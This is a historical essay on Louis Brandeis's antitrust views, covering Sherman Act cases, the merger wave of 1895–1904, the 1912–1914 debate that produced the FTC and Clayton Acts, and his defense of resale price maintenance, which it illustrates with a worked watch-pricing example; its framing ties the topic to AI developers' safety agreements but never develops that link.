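# Louis Brandeis, Cooperation Among Small Firms, and Safety Agreements Between AI Developers

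## Antitrust law before 1912 and the terms of the dispute

Louis Brandeis (1856–1941) was an American lawyer and judge who remains the country's best-known critic of big business. He thought giant corporations were dangerous even when their prices were low. He also defended agreements among competing firms, including kinds that courts often called price-fixing. The two positions look inconsistent, and historians still argue about whether they were. The dispute is now relevant to companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which want to know whether the antitrust law Brandeis argued over allows them to agree with their rivals on safety measures.

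Brandeis practiced law in Boston, advised Woodrow Wilson in the 1912 presidential campaign and sat on the Supreme Court from 1916 to 1939. According to the economists Kirat and Marty in *From the First World War to the National Recovery Administration (1917-1935)*, he wanted to let firms without market power pool information about prices and costs, and to let manufacturers control the retail prices of their own goods. He feared that if antitrust law banned such cooperation, it would encourage the concentration it was meant to prevent. Whether that fear was justified depends on how the courts had applied antitrust law in its first twenty years.

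### What the Sherman Act prohibited

A trust, in the strict sense, is a legal arrangement in which the owners of several companies hand their shares to trustees, who run the companies as one. Standard Oil's lawyers set one up in 1882, and other industries copied it. Lamoreaux (2019), in *The Problem of Bigness*, notes that Standard's share of the American petroleum industry rose from about 4 percent to 90 percent during the 1870s, while the price of refined petroleum fell from about 25 cents a gallon to less than 10. So critics objected mainly to the secret railroad discounts Standard used to force rivals to sell out, and to what its money could do in politics, rather than to high prices.

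States acted against the trusts before Congress did. Their attorneys general sued to revoke the charters of companies that had joined trusts, but in 1889 New Jersey let its corporations own stock in companies from other states, and the trusts moved there and became holding companies. In 1890 the US Congress passed the Sherman Act. Section 1 outlaws "every contract", combination (a trust or any other kind) or conspiracy that restrains trade between states or with foreign countries. Section 2 forbids anyone to monopolize a market or try to. A violation of section 1 therefore requires at least two parties, while section 2 can apply to a firm acting alone. The offense was originally a misdemeanor with a fine of up to $5,000. It is now a felony, with fines of up to $100 million for a corporation, according to Collins's *The Sherman Act*, a marked-up text for law students. Private parties can also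 sue for three times their losses.

Four terms recur in everything that follows.

- A horizontal agreement joins firms that compete with one another, as when two steel mills settle on a price for rails. If competitors agree to fix prices, limit output or divide markets, they form a cartel.
- A vertical agreement joins firms at different stages of the same trade, as when a medicine maker tells druggists the lowest price they may charge.
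- The per se rule condemns certain agreements without inquiry into their effects: the two steel mills lose as soon as the government proves that they agreed, however modest the price.
- The rule of reason judges a restraint by its purpose, setting and effect on competition. A baker who sells his shop and promises not to open another across the street has restrained trade, but a court may find the promise reasonable because nobody would buy the shop without it.

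Neither test appears in the statute. The historian Phillips Sawyer (2019), in *US Antitrust Law and Policy in Historical Perspective*, writes that Congress turned older judge-made prohibitions into a federal law without clarifying how courts should apply them, and scholars have disputed its intentions ever since. Robert Bork argued in the 1960s that Congress wanted only to help consumers by making the economy more efficient. Robert Lande replied that Congress mainly wanted to stop cartels and combinations from taking consumers' money, and secondarily to protect independent firms. Herbert Hovenkamp and others find that Congress was trying to protect competitors as well as consumers. Brandeis's program depends on something like Hovenkamp's reading, because it is hard to see why small sellers should get special latitude if the act serves only buyers.

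### Strict law for separate firms

In *E. C. Knight* (1895), its first major decision under the Sherman Act, the Supreme Court ruled in favor of the "sugar trust", a holding company with more than 90 percent of the country's sugar refining capacity. The Court reasoned that refining sugar was manufacturing and that Congress could regulate only commerce between states.

Two years later, in *United States v. Freight Association* (1897), known to lawyers as the *Trans-Missouri* case, the US Supreme Court ruled on an agreement by which eighteen railways had set freight rates together. The railways argued that they had to cooperate or go bankrupt. A railway cannot put its tracks to another use, they said, so it will carry freight at any rate that covers running expenses, and competing lines will underbid each other until all of them are insolvent. They argued that Congress could not have meant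 to forbid an agreement that only kept rates reasonable.

The argument was self-serving, but it has some merit. *Did Antitrust Policy Cause the Great Merger Wave?* (Bittlingmayer, 1984) illustrates it with two cabs and three passengers. Each passenger will pay up to $7 to reach the airport. Each cab holds two people, and a trip costs the driver $6 whether he carries one or two. The best outcome is for both cabs to go: the ride is worth $21 to the passengers together, the trips cost $12, and $9 is left to share. Competition cannot sustain this outcome. A driver with two passengers breaks even at $3 each, so the drivers undercut each other until the fare falls to $3, and the one with a single passenger loses money and leaves. The remaining driver raises his fare to $7, which brings the other back, and the cycle starts again. An agreement between the drivers, a merger, or a fare set by the city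 would end the cycle, but the example does not show which is best.

The Court conceded that the railways' case had force as policy but rejected it. The statute covered "every" contract in restraint of trade, and the judges would not read in the word "unreasonable". They also doubted that anyone could apply such a standard, since it would mean deciding what profit was reasonable and on what capital. They thought a shipper would sooner give up than pay to prove that a rate was too high, so excusing reasonable agreements would in practice leave the question of reasonableness "to the companies themselves". This problem is probably still the hardest objection to any scheme in which competitors govern themselves.

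In a passage that Brandeis might have written, the US Supreme Court observed in the same opinion that combinations of capital may lower prices and still do harm by driving out "small dealers and worthy men" and turning independent owners into agents of a corporation. Yet the Court was ruling against a contract among separate companies. In 1898 it struck down another railroad rate agreement, due to run for five years from January 1896, because it was so similar to the first.

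### The pipe makers

In *Addyston Pipe and Steel Company v. United States* (1899), the US Supreme Court extended the rule from railways to manufacturers. The case record describes in unusual detail how a cartel worked. Six makers of cast-iron pipe in Ohio, Kentucky, Tennessee and Alabama divided up most of the country. Some cities were each reserved for one member. On orders elsewhere, the firms at first paid a fixed "bonus" per ton into a common pool, but prices did not rise as they had hoped. From June 1895 they held private auctions instead. A central board set the price to the customer, and the order went to whichever firm promised the pool the largest bonus. The losers then quoted higher prices in the public bidding to make it look competitive to the buyer.

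When the water department of St. Louis, a reserved city, asked for bids on 2,800 tons of pipe in February 1896, the association had already given the job to a company in Bessemer, Alabama, at $24 a ton. That company's vice president wrote to the others that two outside bidders would be necessary, and two members bid $24.37 and $24.57. The foundry in Chattanooga could have delivered the same pipe at a profit for $17 to $18 a ton, so the city overpaid by roughly $17,000 to $20,000. Nearly all of the excess went into the pool, because the bonus on the order was $6.50 a ton. A month earlier, Chattanooga's managers had told their representative that they would let rivals make the pipe and take the bonus money if rivals wanted to bid bonuses so high.

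The pipe makers defended their agreement as a response to ruinous competition, as the railways had. William Howard Taft, the future president, rejected that defense in 1898, writing for the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. He distinguished ancillary restraints, which serve a larger lawful bargain, from naked ones, which do not. The baker's promise not to compete is ancillary because it protects the sale of his shop, and a court can judge whether the promise goes further than the sale requires. Taft held that a contract is void if its sole object is to restrain competition and keep up prices, because a court then has no larger bargain against which to measure the restraint. The US Supreme Court affirmed the decision but limited the order to interstate trade.

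The six companies were mid-sized. The largest could make 45,000 tons a year, less than an eighth of the total capacity in the territory they divided among themselves. Together they controlled about two thirds of the output there, and distant competitors had to pay freight, so the group could raise prices. It charged one city at least a third more than the price at which one of the companies could have sold at a profit. The case is a problem for the view that agreements should be judged only by the size of the firms that make them.

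### The merger wave

The pipe makers merged in 1898, the year of the appeals ruling. Bittlingmayer counts theirs among at least five mergers that closely followed antitrust action against a cartel. Lamoreaux counts about 1,800 firms that disappeared into nearly 160 combinations between 1895 and 1904. On a conservative estimate, a third of these combinations began with more than 70 percent of their markets, and half with more than 40 percent. Creanza counts more than 2,600 firms and puts the assets merged in 1899, the peak year, at 12.5 percent of gross national product.

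Phillips Sawyer says that the Court's strictness toward contracts gave firms an incentive to combine, since a single corporation drew less suspicion than a group of independent firms with an agreement. Bittlingmayer makes the fullest case that the law caused the mergers. Mergers in manufacturing and mining absorbed 69 firms in 1897, 303 in 1898 and 1,208 in 1899, right after the decisions against cartels. Businessmen drew the connection at the time. *Iron Age*, the metal industry's trade journal, predicted that the *Addyston* ruling would push manufacturers to consolidate, and thought this would be worse for the public than the agreements. In 1903 lawyers told the du Pont explosives company that its mix of cartel agreements and subsidiaries was "absolutely illegal", and one advised it to rely on a single corporation instead. Charles Flint, who promoted many of the mergers, testified that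 German courts upheld agreements among competitors and that Germany had seen fewer combinations as a result.

There are also good reasons to doubt that antitrust law pushed many firms to merge. The federal government brought only seven cases against horizontal agreements between 1895 and 1899, when hundreds of cartels were apparently operating, and the historian Hans Thorelli thought the risk of prosecution was too small to have influenced many firms. The economist George Stigler pointed out that Britain had a merger wave in the same years, although British law merely refused to enforce cartel agreements and did not punish them. Bittlingmayer replies that the British wave was much smaller (the American mergers involved 17 times as much capital) and occurred more in textiles and brewing than in metals.

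Lamoreaux, in *The Great Merger Movement*, emphasizes other causes. Heavy industries had rushed to build expensive new plants after 1887, and the depression that began in 1893 set off price wars too severe for ordinary collusion to contain. When stock prices recovered at the end of the decade, manufacturers merged to end the price wars. On this account, the cartels were failing anyway. Some evidence from well before the Sherman Act supports this. After an oil refiners' pool collapsed in 1872, John D. Rockefeller of Standard Oil dismissed all such arrangements as "ropes of sand". Bittlingmayer could ask in response why most firms waited until after 1897 to merge, even though New Jersey had offered them a convenient holding-company law since 1889.

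The price wars explain why manufacturers wanted to stop competing, and the law helps to explain why so many did so by merging. The law probably strengthened a preference for merging that many of them already had. Brandeis's fear therefore had a real basis, but legal cartels might not have kept those firms separate. Merging did not work especially well either, because higher prices drew in new rivals. Most of the consolidations lost market share quickly unless they could block entry, as U.S. Steel did through its control of ore.

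### The turn against some giants

Mergers stopped being legally safe in 1904, when the Supreme Court dissolved the Northern Securities Company, a New Jersey holding company that controlled several competing railroads. President Theodore Roosevelt's administration had sued the company, and the Court ruled against it under both sections of the Sherman Act. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, arguing that a merger creates a new company, which state law should govern. Phillips Sawyer thinks the decision likely reduced enthusiasm for mergers.

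In 1911 the Court broke Standard Oil into thirty-four companies and ruled against American Tobacco. It also held that only unreasonable restraints of trade violated the act, reversing its literal reading of 1897. (The Court gave this rule of reason its more familiar form in 1918.) Size alone did not violate the act. As Lamoreaux reads the Standard Oil opinion, great size raised a presumption of intent to monopolize, and the government then had to show that the company had grown by shutting others out of the trade rather than by normal methods. Chief Justice Edward White examined what Standard had done to its competitors and did not try to calculate what consumers had lost.

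A large corporation could thus defend itself by pointing to its conduct. Separate firms acting together were in a worse position, or at best an unclear one. Lamoreaux holds that price-fixing agreements among them remained illegal per se after 1911, while Bittlingmayer holds that *Standard Oil* undid the per se rule and that the Court did not firmly restore it until 1927. A lawyer for a group of small manufacturers could not have known at the time whether the rule still applied. Also in 1911, the Court struck down a medicine maker's contracts that set retail prices.

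The Sherman Act contains no size threshold. It applies equally to a railroad system and a handful of foundries, and the courts also used it against striking unions. Brandeis wanted whether firms could coordinate to depend on their market power, a distinction Congress had not written into the Act. In 1897 the Supreme Court refused to let companies decide what was reasonable, and in 1911 it gave that task to judges, who would rule on each arrangement years after the firms had made it. No agency could give competitors a binding answer beforehand on whether their plan was lawful.

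## Regulated competition against regulated monopoly, 1911–1914

In May 1911 the Supreme Court held that only unreasonable restraints of trade were illegal, which left businessmen to guess which restraints were unreasonable. The Senate opened an inquiry that year into what changes the law needed, and Brandeis testified in December. According to *A Brief History* of the Federal Trade Commission, the inquiry laid the groundwork for the statute that created the commission. For the next two years Brandeis argued, before Congress and in magazines, that the country had to choose between two policies. Regulated monopoly meant accepting the giant corporations and having a federal commission supervise them. Regulated competition, which he favored, meant setting legal rules for rivalry so that independent firms could survive and, within limits, cooperate. In *The Solution of the Trust Problem*, an article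 of November 1913, he called this the difference between "industrial liberty and industrial absolutism".

### Brandeis's case against the trusts

Brandeis had several independent objections to bigness, one of which concerned efficiency. In *Trusts and Efficiency*, published in Collier's Weekly (1912), he argued that every line of business has a "unit of greatest efficiency", the size beyond which the disadvantages of growth outweigh the advantages. This size differs between trades, between firms in the same trade and over time, and firms can discover it only through experience. The limit comes largely from the person in charge. Good organization lets a firm grow larger, but it cannot replace the chief executive's judgment.

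Brandeis conceded that a firm can be too small. He denied only that any American industry had to become a monopoly to reach its best size, which is a weaker claim than "small firms are efficient". He also understood that heavy industry had technical reasons to operate on a large scale. Berk (1994), in *Neither Markets nor Administration*, cites Brandeis's testimony about U.S. Steel. Brandeis accepted that parts of smelting and hot rolling had to run around the clock, and for that reason he argued for an eight-hour working day rather than a ten-hour one.

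Brandeis attributed the trusts to finance and the exclusion of rivals rather than to efficiency. His main example was the purchase of Andrew Carnegie's steel company in 1901. The promoters of U.S. Steel paid for it in securities with a market value of about $447 million. The federal Commissioner of Corporations put the Carnegie company's tangible assets at about $198 million, an estimate Brandeis considered very generous. Brandeis called the difference of roughly $250 million a bribe to make the world's lowest-cost steelmaker retire. The bankers had recently merged seventeen tube mills worth $19 million, issued $80 million of securities against them and kept $20 million of those securities as their fee. They had a motive to buy Carnegie out because a price war with him could have wiped out such paper values.

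Brandeis used the Tobacco Trust to argue that high profits came from control of the market. In 1908 the trust earned 4 percent on its tangible assets in cigars, where it had about an eighth of the country's business. Its subsidiaries in smoking tobacco, where it had three quarters of the business, earned 103.5 percent. The same managers ran both departments with the same resources. Cigars and smoking tobacco are different trades, so the comparison is not conclusive, but the difference in profits is hard to explain by good management alone. Brandeis added that trusts kept losing market share unless they bought their competitors. U.S. Steel's share of the country's steel ingots and castings fell from 65.7 percent in 1901 to 54.3 percent in 1910, even though it had acquired several rivals.

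The Carnegie story is awkward for Brandeis, though. He quoted two witnesses, one a director of U.S. Steel, who said that without the merger Carnegie would have come to dominate the steel industry or own most of it. If they were right, competition in steel was leading to a near-monopoly, won by efficiency. Yet Brandeis held that one firm's greater efficiency never suppresses competition. He would probably have answered that no successor could have matched Carnegie, so the company would eventually have lost its lead. In any case, the bills he supported would have let Carnegie try, because they set no limit on how large a firm could become through its own growth.

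Brandeis's political objection to monopoly did not depend on costs, so proof that U.S. Steel made cheap rails would not have answered it. He wrote in 1913 that no method of regulation could remove the "menace inherent in private monopoly and overweening financial power", and that if an industry ever did need a monopoly, the public should own it. In early 1915 he told a federal commission that Americans could have every material good they wanted and still be "a nation of slaves".

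### Roosevelt's reply

Theodore Roosevelt ran for president in 1912 as the candidate of the new Progressive Party. He had a reputation as a trustbuster, but by then he thought lawsuits were the wrong way to deal with trusts. Crane (2023) writes that Roosevelt was privately unhappy with the breakup of Standard Oil, and that he thought the trusts were inevitable and trying to break them up was foolish.

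Roosevelt took his program partly from Charles Van Hise, the president of the University of Wisconsin, who wrote *Concentration and Control*. In the passage Roosevelt quoted when he accepted the nomination, Van Hise argued that industry cannot advance without concentration and cooperation, that both must be controlled to protect the public, and that only an administrative commission can control them adequately. *The Origins of the FTC* (Winerman, 2003) describes Roosevelt's plan to expand the Bureau of Corporations, an investigating agency he had secured in 1903, so that it could regulate the trusts instead of dissolving them. As a last resort, the government would set prices directly.

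The other important adviser was George W. Perkins, a former partner in J. P. Morgan's bank and a director of U.S. Steel. A senator asked Perkins whether ten steel companies of $150 million each could be as efficient as one of nearly $1.5 billion. Perkins said no, mainly because he believed ten companies could not compete with Germany in foreign trade as effectively as one.

Roosevelt had good arguments for regulating large companies through a commission. A court could dissolve a company or acquit it, while a commission could supervise it year after year. Kirat and Marty describe the aim as ensuring that the public got a fair share of the gains from large scale. Lawsuits could also target companies that had done nothing obviously wrong. In a text reprinted by Standard Ebooks, Roosevelt quoted his former Secretary of the Interior, James Garfield, on the government's suit against U.S. Steel.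 Garfield saw no sign of the unfair methods found in the oil and tobacco cases, and he understood that the company's competitors had been gaining strength for six or seven years. He called the suit "destructive litigation" and wanted "constructive legislation" instead.

The state commissions that controlled gas and other utilities were also a working precedent for regulating private monopolies. Brandeis approved of those commissions. The Benton Institute's *Brandeis, Competition, and Sectorial Regulation* explains that he treated local gas, water and telephone monopolies as exceptions and would not extend price-setting to industry in general. The exception is sensible, since two sets of gas mains under one street are wasteful, but it means he could not consistently hold that regulating a private monopoly never works.

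Brandeis and Wilson had a better argument when they asked who would control the commission. In *Benevolence, or Justice?*, a chapter of his campaign book, Wilson pointed out that Perkins, the organizer of the Steel Trust and the Harvester Trust, had played a prominent part in founding the party that now proposed to regulate trusts. Wilson told an audience in September 1912 that he did not want "a smug lot of experts" sitting behind closed doors in Washington to "play providence" to him. Brandeis made the same argument to social reformers, many of whom supported Roosevelt for his promises on labor and welfare. The editor Paul Kellogg heard him speak in New York that October. Kellogg (1912) reported to Jane Addams, one of Roosevelt's best-known supporters, that Brandeis had called those promises a hollow superstructure built on the policy of regulating monopolies, a policy he blamed on Perkins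 and Roosevelt.

In *Trusts and the Export Trade* (Collier's Weekly, 1912), Brandeis reported that American exports of crude steel and iron products grew by 33 percent in the ten years after U.S. Steel was founded, while Britain's grew by 43 percent and Germany's by 480 percent. Neither Britain nor Germany had a steel company of comparable size.

Brandeis and Van Hise debated at the Economic Club of New York on November 1, 1912, days before the election, under the title *The Regulation of Competition Versus The Regulation of Monopoly*. Brandeis's program was closer to Roosevelt's than the title suggests. Both men kept industry in private hands and thought the Sherman Act needed supplementing. Eugene Debs, the Socialist candidate, wanted to nationalize the trusts, and President Taft wanted to leave the rule of reason to judges. Brandeis took most of his evidence from reports by Herbert Knox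 Smith, the head of the bureau Roosevelt wanted to expand.

Roosevelt and Brandeis also agreed that competing firms should sometimes cooperate. Roosevelt would have allowed both cooperation and concentration under government supervision. Brandeis wanted cooperation to replace concentration, which is why he cared so much about the size of the firms involved.

### The agreements Brandeis would have allowed

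In a November 1911 letter that Winerman quotes, Brandeis wrote that the government should encourage "not combination, but co-operation". He was more guarded in Senate testimony that Berk quotes, saying he could imagine conditions in which competition would survive only if the law permitted "some kind of trade agreements".

An agreement that restricts competition can sometimes preserve it. Suppose twenty small mills are selling below cost. If the law forbids them to agree on anything, some will fail and others will sell out to a consolidation, leaving buyers with a few large firms. A limited agreement would reduce competition for a time but keep twenty independent owners in business. The argument works only if the mills would otherwise have failed or merged, and if they go back to competing afterwards.

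Brandeis compared an agreement with a merger in his discussion of the German steel cartel. The cartel joined thirty-six separately owned companies that controlled 95 percent of German production. For a limited term, a central syndicate fixed their prices and limited how much each could sell. It did not control their manufacturing methods, raw materials or labor policy, and members could use as much of their own steel as they liked to make finished goods. Brandeis thought this freedom might largely explain why German steel cost no more to produce than it had ten or twelve years earlier, while American costs had risen greatly.

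He did not recommend the cartel as a model, however. He reported complaints that it had raised prices, let quality slip and held back firms that might have grown. It also sold steel abroad for up to 20 percent less than at home, which gave foreign machine makers an advantage over German ones. Germany's exports were therefore high partly because of the kind of pricing Brandeis condemned in American trusts. He concluded that the Germans had kept some of the benefits of competition without escaping the evils of combination, so the agreements he wanted for American firms had to be weaker than the cartel.

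Brandeis's first condition for cooperation was that the firms be small. Kirat and Marty describe the cooperation he favored as a remedy for firms without market power, which knew less about their markets than their large rivals did. Membership would be voluntary, the information would be open, and each firm would remain free to set its own prices. In 1912 he supported bills, sponsored by Senator Robert La Follette and Representatives Irvine Lenroot and Augustus Stanley, that applied a size test to competing businesses that had combined in restraint of trade. If they controlled more than 30 percent of the country's business, a court would presume the combination unreasonable unless they could explain it.

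Under these bills, a court would have conducted the official review, and the review would have been stricter than the 30 percent line suggests. Competitors who had combined in restraint of trade would have had to prove that the restraint was consistent with the public welfare, whatever their market share, so small firms would have escaped the presumption but still carried the burden of proof. National market share is also a poor measure of market power in trades where freight is expensive, as it was for the cast-iron pipe makers who overcharged St. Louis.

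Some conduct stayed forbidden to firms of any size. Competitors could not agree to form a monopoly. The Benton Institute's *From Broad Goals to Antitrust Legislative Standards* lists practices that Brandeis told Congress to ban outright, among them:

- cutting prices in one town to drive out a local rival
- leasing a machine on condition that the customer buy nothing from anyone else
- spying on competitors, bribery and buying trade secrets
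- running a fake independent company.

He also disapproved of the "Gary dinners", where steel executives invited by the head of U.S. Steel announced their plans to one another. Nobody at the dinners made a formal promise, but Brandeis held that they kept steel prices up, and he attributed the sharp fall in prices in 1911 mainly to the end of the dinners. In form, the dinners were much like the exchanges of information he wanted for small firms, but Brandeis thought they differed in who attended and in whether outsiders could see what the participants learned.

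### The laws of 1914

Wilson, the Democratic candidate, had attacked monopoly in general terms and needed a program. On September 27, 1912, Wilson (1912) telegraphed Brandeis to ask for "the actual measures by which competition can be effectively regulated", so that they could counter their opponents. Brandeis sent proposals three days later. The New York Times' *Wilson Defines Position On Trusts* (1912) reports that by October 11 Wilson was telling a crowd of 8,000 in Cleveland that no company should be allowed to undercut a new competitor in one local market with prices it did not charge elsewhere.

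Wilson did not adopt all of Brandeis's views. He approved of companies that had grown large through efficiency, though he thought mergers rarely made companies more efficient, and during the campaign he resisted breaking up the trusts. He expected competition to shrink them once the law stopped their unfair practices. Brandeis's own figures on the trusts' declining market shares arguably supported Wilson, since the government has less need to dissolve trusts that are already losing market share. Wilson changed his mind about dissolution soon after the election.

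His larger change came in 1914. Wilson had promised precise definitions of illegal conduct, backed by criminal penalties, and a bill introduced by Representative Henry Clayton was meant to supply them. The definitions proved hard to write. After a meeting with Brandeis and three men who later became commissioners, above all the lawyer George Rublee, Wilson gave up the strong version of the Clayton bill and endorsed a strong commission instead. Congress then passed two statutes:

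- The Federal Trade Commission Act created a commission (the FTC) and authorized it to order companies to stop "unfair methods of competition", a phrase Congress left undefined.
- The Clayton Act kept a shorter list of specific prohibitions, including certain kinds of price discrimination, exclusive dealing, purchases of rivals' stock and directors shared between competitors. It also gave labor unions and farm cooperatives some protection from antitrust suits.

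Brandeis's view of a commission shifted less than Wilson's. Winerman places Brandeis's position in 1912 between that of Taft, who had little interest in a commission, and that of Roosevelt, who wanted one with sweeping powers. In his Harper's Weekly article of November 1913, Brandeis still put definite prohibitions first and better court procedures second, with a federal board or commission to supplement them. By the summer of 1914 he was helping to persuade Wilson to rely mainly on a commission and a general standard. He now accepted much more official discretion than his 1913 program implied, but he never accepted a commission that would set prices or license monopolies.

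Brandeis won on those points. The FTC could not fix prices or protect anyone from prosecution under the Sherman Act. Congress also outlawed several practices he had campaigned against. But he did not get the 30 percent presumption, and Congress replaced many of the definitions he had wanted with the general standard. The commission was also weaker than it looked, because until 1938 it could only ask a court for an injunction if a company ignored one of its orders.

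Brandeis also failed to secure lawful trade agreements for small firms, partly because of the limits he had wanted on the FTC. A commission that could exempt agreements from the Sherman Act might have sheltered the trusts as well as the twenty mills, but without that power the FTC could not shelter the mills. In 1916 Wilson praised the commission's members as men who could tell business "Go on", where lawyers at the Department of Justice could only cry "Stop!" Winerman notes that the statute did not mention assistance to business. The Department of Justice could still prosecute a manufacturer who had acted on the commission's encouragement.

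Some scholars think big business got what it wanted anyway. *Competition for Antitrust* describes the founding of the FTC as regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry shapes its regulator, and gives the central role to the National Civic Federation, which had close ties to business. The federation may well have influenced the outcome. But Congress did not create the kind of commission that large companies had the most to gain from, one that could approve their plans in advance and shield them from lawsuits.

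Magnuson (2026), in *The Lost Origins of Antitrust*, argues more broadly that the legislators of 1890 and 1914 wanted to channel cooperation rather than eliminate it. That may be right about their general outlook, but he counts raising capital, hiring employees and signing contracts as cooperation, and hardly anyone thinks Congress opposed those. In 1914 Congress left the Sherman Act's prohibition unchanged for agreements between ordinary competitors.

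### Berk's reading of the program

Berk's 1994 article is the main attempt to treat regulated competition as a theory in its own right. He was answering the historian Martin Sklar, who argued that the old economy of competing, owner-run firms had already passed by 1912, and that the remaining dispute was over whether corporations or the state would administer prices and investment. If so, Brandeis was defending an economy that no longer existed. Berk objects that scholars as different as Richard Hofstadter, Thomas McCraw and Robert Bork had confused Brandeis's approach with traditional political economy, the older belief in competition among small proprietors. He reads Brandeis as holding a third position, in which firms compete under public rules and also learn from one another through associations, so that neither an unregulated market nor an administrator runs the industry.

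Part of the disagreement is about which firms suffered from price wars. Lamoreaux found that makers of specialty writing paper had low fixed costs and could cut production in a slump and wait for better times, unlike newsprint mills, which had to keep running. Berk points to research on specialty manufacturers that suggests waiting was not so easy. Makers of sanitary pottery, for example, needed stable prices to develop new products and pass on skills. If Berk is right, small producers in such trades had a reason to cooperate other than becoming a monopoly, though buyers would still have paid the higher prices.

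Berk's reading fits what Brandeis wrote better than the view that he simply disliked large firms, because it explains both his interest in cooperation and his refusal to cap growth. It is less convincing about how the program would have run without administrators, since somebody outside the industry had to decide which agreements preserved competition and which merely raised prices. Brandeis assigned that job partly to judges and partly to a commission. Congress created the commission in 1914 but did not let it give agreements binding approval.

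## Brandeis's defense of resale price maintenance, 1908–1919

While Congress debated agreements among competitors, Brandeis was also campaigning for resale price maintenance, a vertical agreement in which a manufacturer sets the lowest price at which retailers may sell its product. He thought it would help small manufacturers and independent shopkeepers survive against the trusts and the big stores. The obvious objection is that it makes buyers pay more. Phillips Sawyer, who wrote a book on the movement, admits on the Legal History Blog (2018) that the practice "looks a lot like price-fixing".

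### How a manufacturer set the retail price

A manufacturer that used contracts would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It put a brand on its watch and advertised it nationally at one dollar.
2. It sold the watch to wholesalers and shops for less than a dollar. The difference was the dealers' margin.
3. It had each shop promise not to sell below a dollar, and had each wholesaler promise to supply only shops that had signed.
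4. It stopped supplying any shop that broke the promise, and sometimes sued.

*Price Standardization* (Sutherland, 1920), a lecture by a former senator who later joined the Supreme Court, describes several other methods of maintaining resale prices. A manufacturer could print the price on the package and treat that notice as binding, or pay rebates to shops that kept to the price. It could make shops its agents and keep ownership of the goods until a customer bought them. Or it could sign nothing and refuse to supply discounters.

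Advocates claimed the power to set resale prices only for goods that buyers could identify by a brand, patent or copyright. Under this limit, an apple grower could set the grocer's price only if the apples were packed in marked cartons. Sutherland saw that the limit excluded very little, because a producer can put a mark on almost anything.

### The Supreme Court's objections

In 1908 the Supreme Court held that a publisher could not use its copyright to fix a book's retail price by printing a notice. The Court's more important decision was *Dr. Miles Medical Company v. John D. Park & Sons Company* (1911), which came a month before *Standard Oil*. Dr. Miles made medicines from secret formulas and had contracts with more than 400 wholesalers and 25,000 retailers, according to LexPlug's summary of the case for law students. Park was a wholesaler that refused to sign a contract. It allegedly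 bought the medicines from other dealers at reduced prices, according to Whittemore's summary of the case. Dr. Miles sued to stop Park from inducing its dealers to break their contracts.

Dunn explains the Court's reasoning in *Resale Price Maintenance*, a Yale Law Journal article. A company that sells its goods outright gives up control of them, and the new owner may resell at any price. Dr. Miles could charge dealers whatever it liked, but once it had sold to them, Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote, the public "is entitled to whatever advantage may be derived from competition" among the dealers. The company argued that price cuts damaged its business and that its own prices were reasonable. Hughes answered that a benefit to the parties could not justify ending that competition.

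The Court had formally asked whether the contracts were reasonable, but neither a fair price nor the absence of a monopoly could justify them. That left manufacturers with almost no defense, so lawyers came to treat the contracts as illegal per se. The Court overruled the decision in 2007. Phillips Sawyer emphasizes another part of the reasoning, that the contracts helped retailers combine to fix prices. If 25,000 druggists each promise Dr. Miles to charge a dollar, customers face the same uniform price as if the druggists had promised one another.

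Justice Holmes dissented alone. He pointed out that Dr. Miles could get the same result lawfully by keeping ownership of the medicines and making the druggists its agents. He also doubted that the public would gain in the long run from "permitting knaves to cut reasonable prices" for purposes of their own.

In *Bauer v. O'Donnell* (1913), the Court extended its position to patented goods by five votes to four. The case concerned Sanatogen, a patented product with a price notice on the package. The majority held that a patent gave its owner the exclusive right to sell the product, but no control over the price once a shop had bought it.

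### Brandeis's reply

Brandeis answered the Court in *Competition That Kills*, also known as *Cutthroat Prices*, published in Harper's Weekly in November 1913. He complained first that the rule treated large and small companies unequally. Standard Oil could control the retail price of its oil by selling from its own tank wagons. A manufacturer that had to sell through independent shops could control its retail price only by contract, and the Court had made such contracts void. Brandeis predicted that small manufacturers would respond by combining with chain stores, or with each other to open new chains.

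Brandeis had made the same argument about cartels and mergers, and it is stronger here. The law allowed a company to set prices in its own shops but not in someone else's, and Sutherland agreed that only a manufacturer with very large capital could distribute through agents. But Brandeis named no manufacturer that had merged for this reason. Large manufacturers also used fixed prices. One of his own examples, the five-cent Uneeda biscuit, came from the National Biscuit Company, a large consolidation of 1898. Opponents of price maintenance argued that it went together with national advertising, which big companies could afford more easily.

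His second argument distinguished one manufacturer's price from a price that rivals had agreed on. An independent watchmaker who sets a retail price of a dollar does so "at his peril". If a dollar is too much, customers will buy another watch, and if the watch sells well anyway, its high profits will attract new competitors. If all the watchmakers agree on a dollar, customers can't avoid that price by switching brands. Price maintenance therefore ends competition among shops selling one brand but leaves competition between brands.

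Some state courts had accepted this distinction. In 1909 the California Supreme Court enforced a retail price for one producer's olive oil because he made only a small part of the supply. Washington's supreme court did the same for a brand of flour in 1913. The distinction is sound as long as rival brands exist and their makers set prices independently.

The third argument was about loss leaders, goods that a store sells below cost to attract customers. Brandeis called them "mis-leaders". A store that sold the well-known Dollar Ingersoll watch for 67 cents lost money on each one. According to Brandeis, the store wanted customers to infer that its suits and gold rings were equally cheap, although those had no standard price to check against.

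### A dollar watch at 65 cents

In a hypothetical example, ten small shops each sell 30 watches a month for a dollar apiece. They buy the watches for 70 cents from a maker who spends 55 cents to produce each one and so earns 15 cents. A department store then buys 400 of the watches at 70 cents and advertises them at 65. It loses $20 on the watches, but it makes $30 overall if 100 of the customers also buy another item that earns the store 50 cents.

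A small shop can match the department store's price and lose five cents a watch, or keep charging a dollar and look greedy. Suppose the ten shops keep their price and sell three watches each, and that by the next month, when the department store moves on to fountain pens, six of them have stopped carrying the watch.

| | With a one-dollar floor | Month of the sale, no floor | Each later month, no floor |
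|---|---|---|---|
| Small shops' sales | 300 | 30 | 120 |
| Department store's sales | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| Small shops' total margin | $90 | $9 | $36 |
| Maker's profit | $45 | $64.50 | $18 |
| Buyer's price | $1 | 65 cents at the store | $1, where a shop still has it |

The sale earns the maker an extra $19.50 in the first month and costs it $27 in every month after that. The 400 buyers save $140 on watches. Even if the store's extra profit on other goods comes entirely from overcharging, buyers lose only $50 of that saving, although the 100 who overpaid each end up 15 cents worse off. Buyers as a group are worse off only later, when some can no longer find the watch.

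Whether the price cut hurts the maker therefore depends almost entirely on whether the small shops drop the brand. If all ten keep selling it, the maker gains a month of free advertising. Opponents of resale price maintenance held this view, according to Sutherland. They argued that customers were not fooled, that the manufacturer still received its wholesale price, and that the sale was simply a way to bring people into the store. They also pointed out that many branded goods had never had a fixed retail price, without trade in them collapsing.

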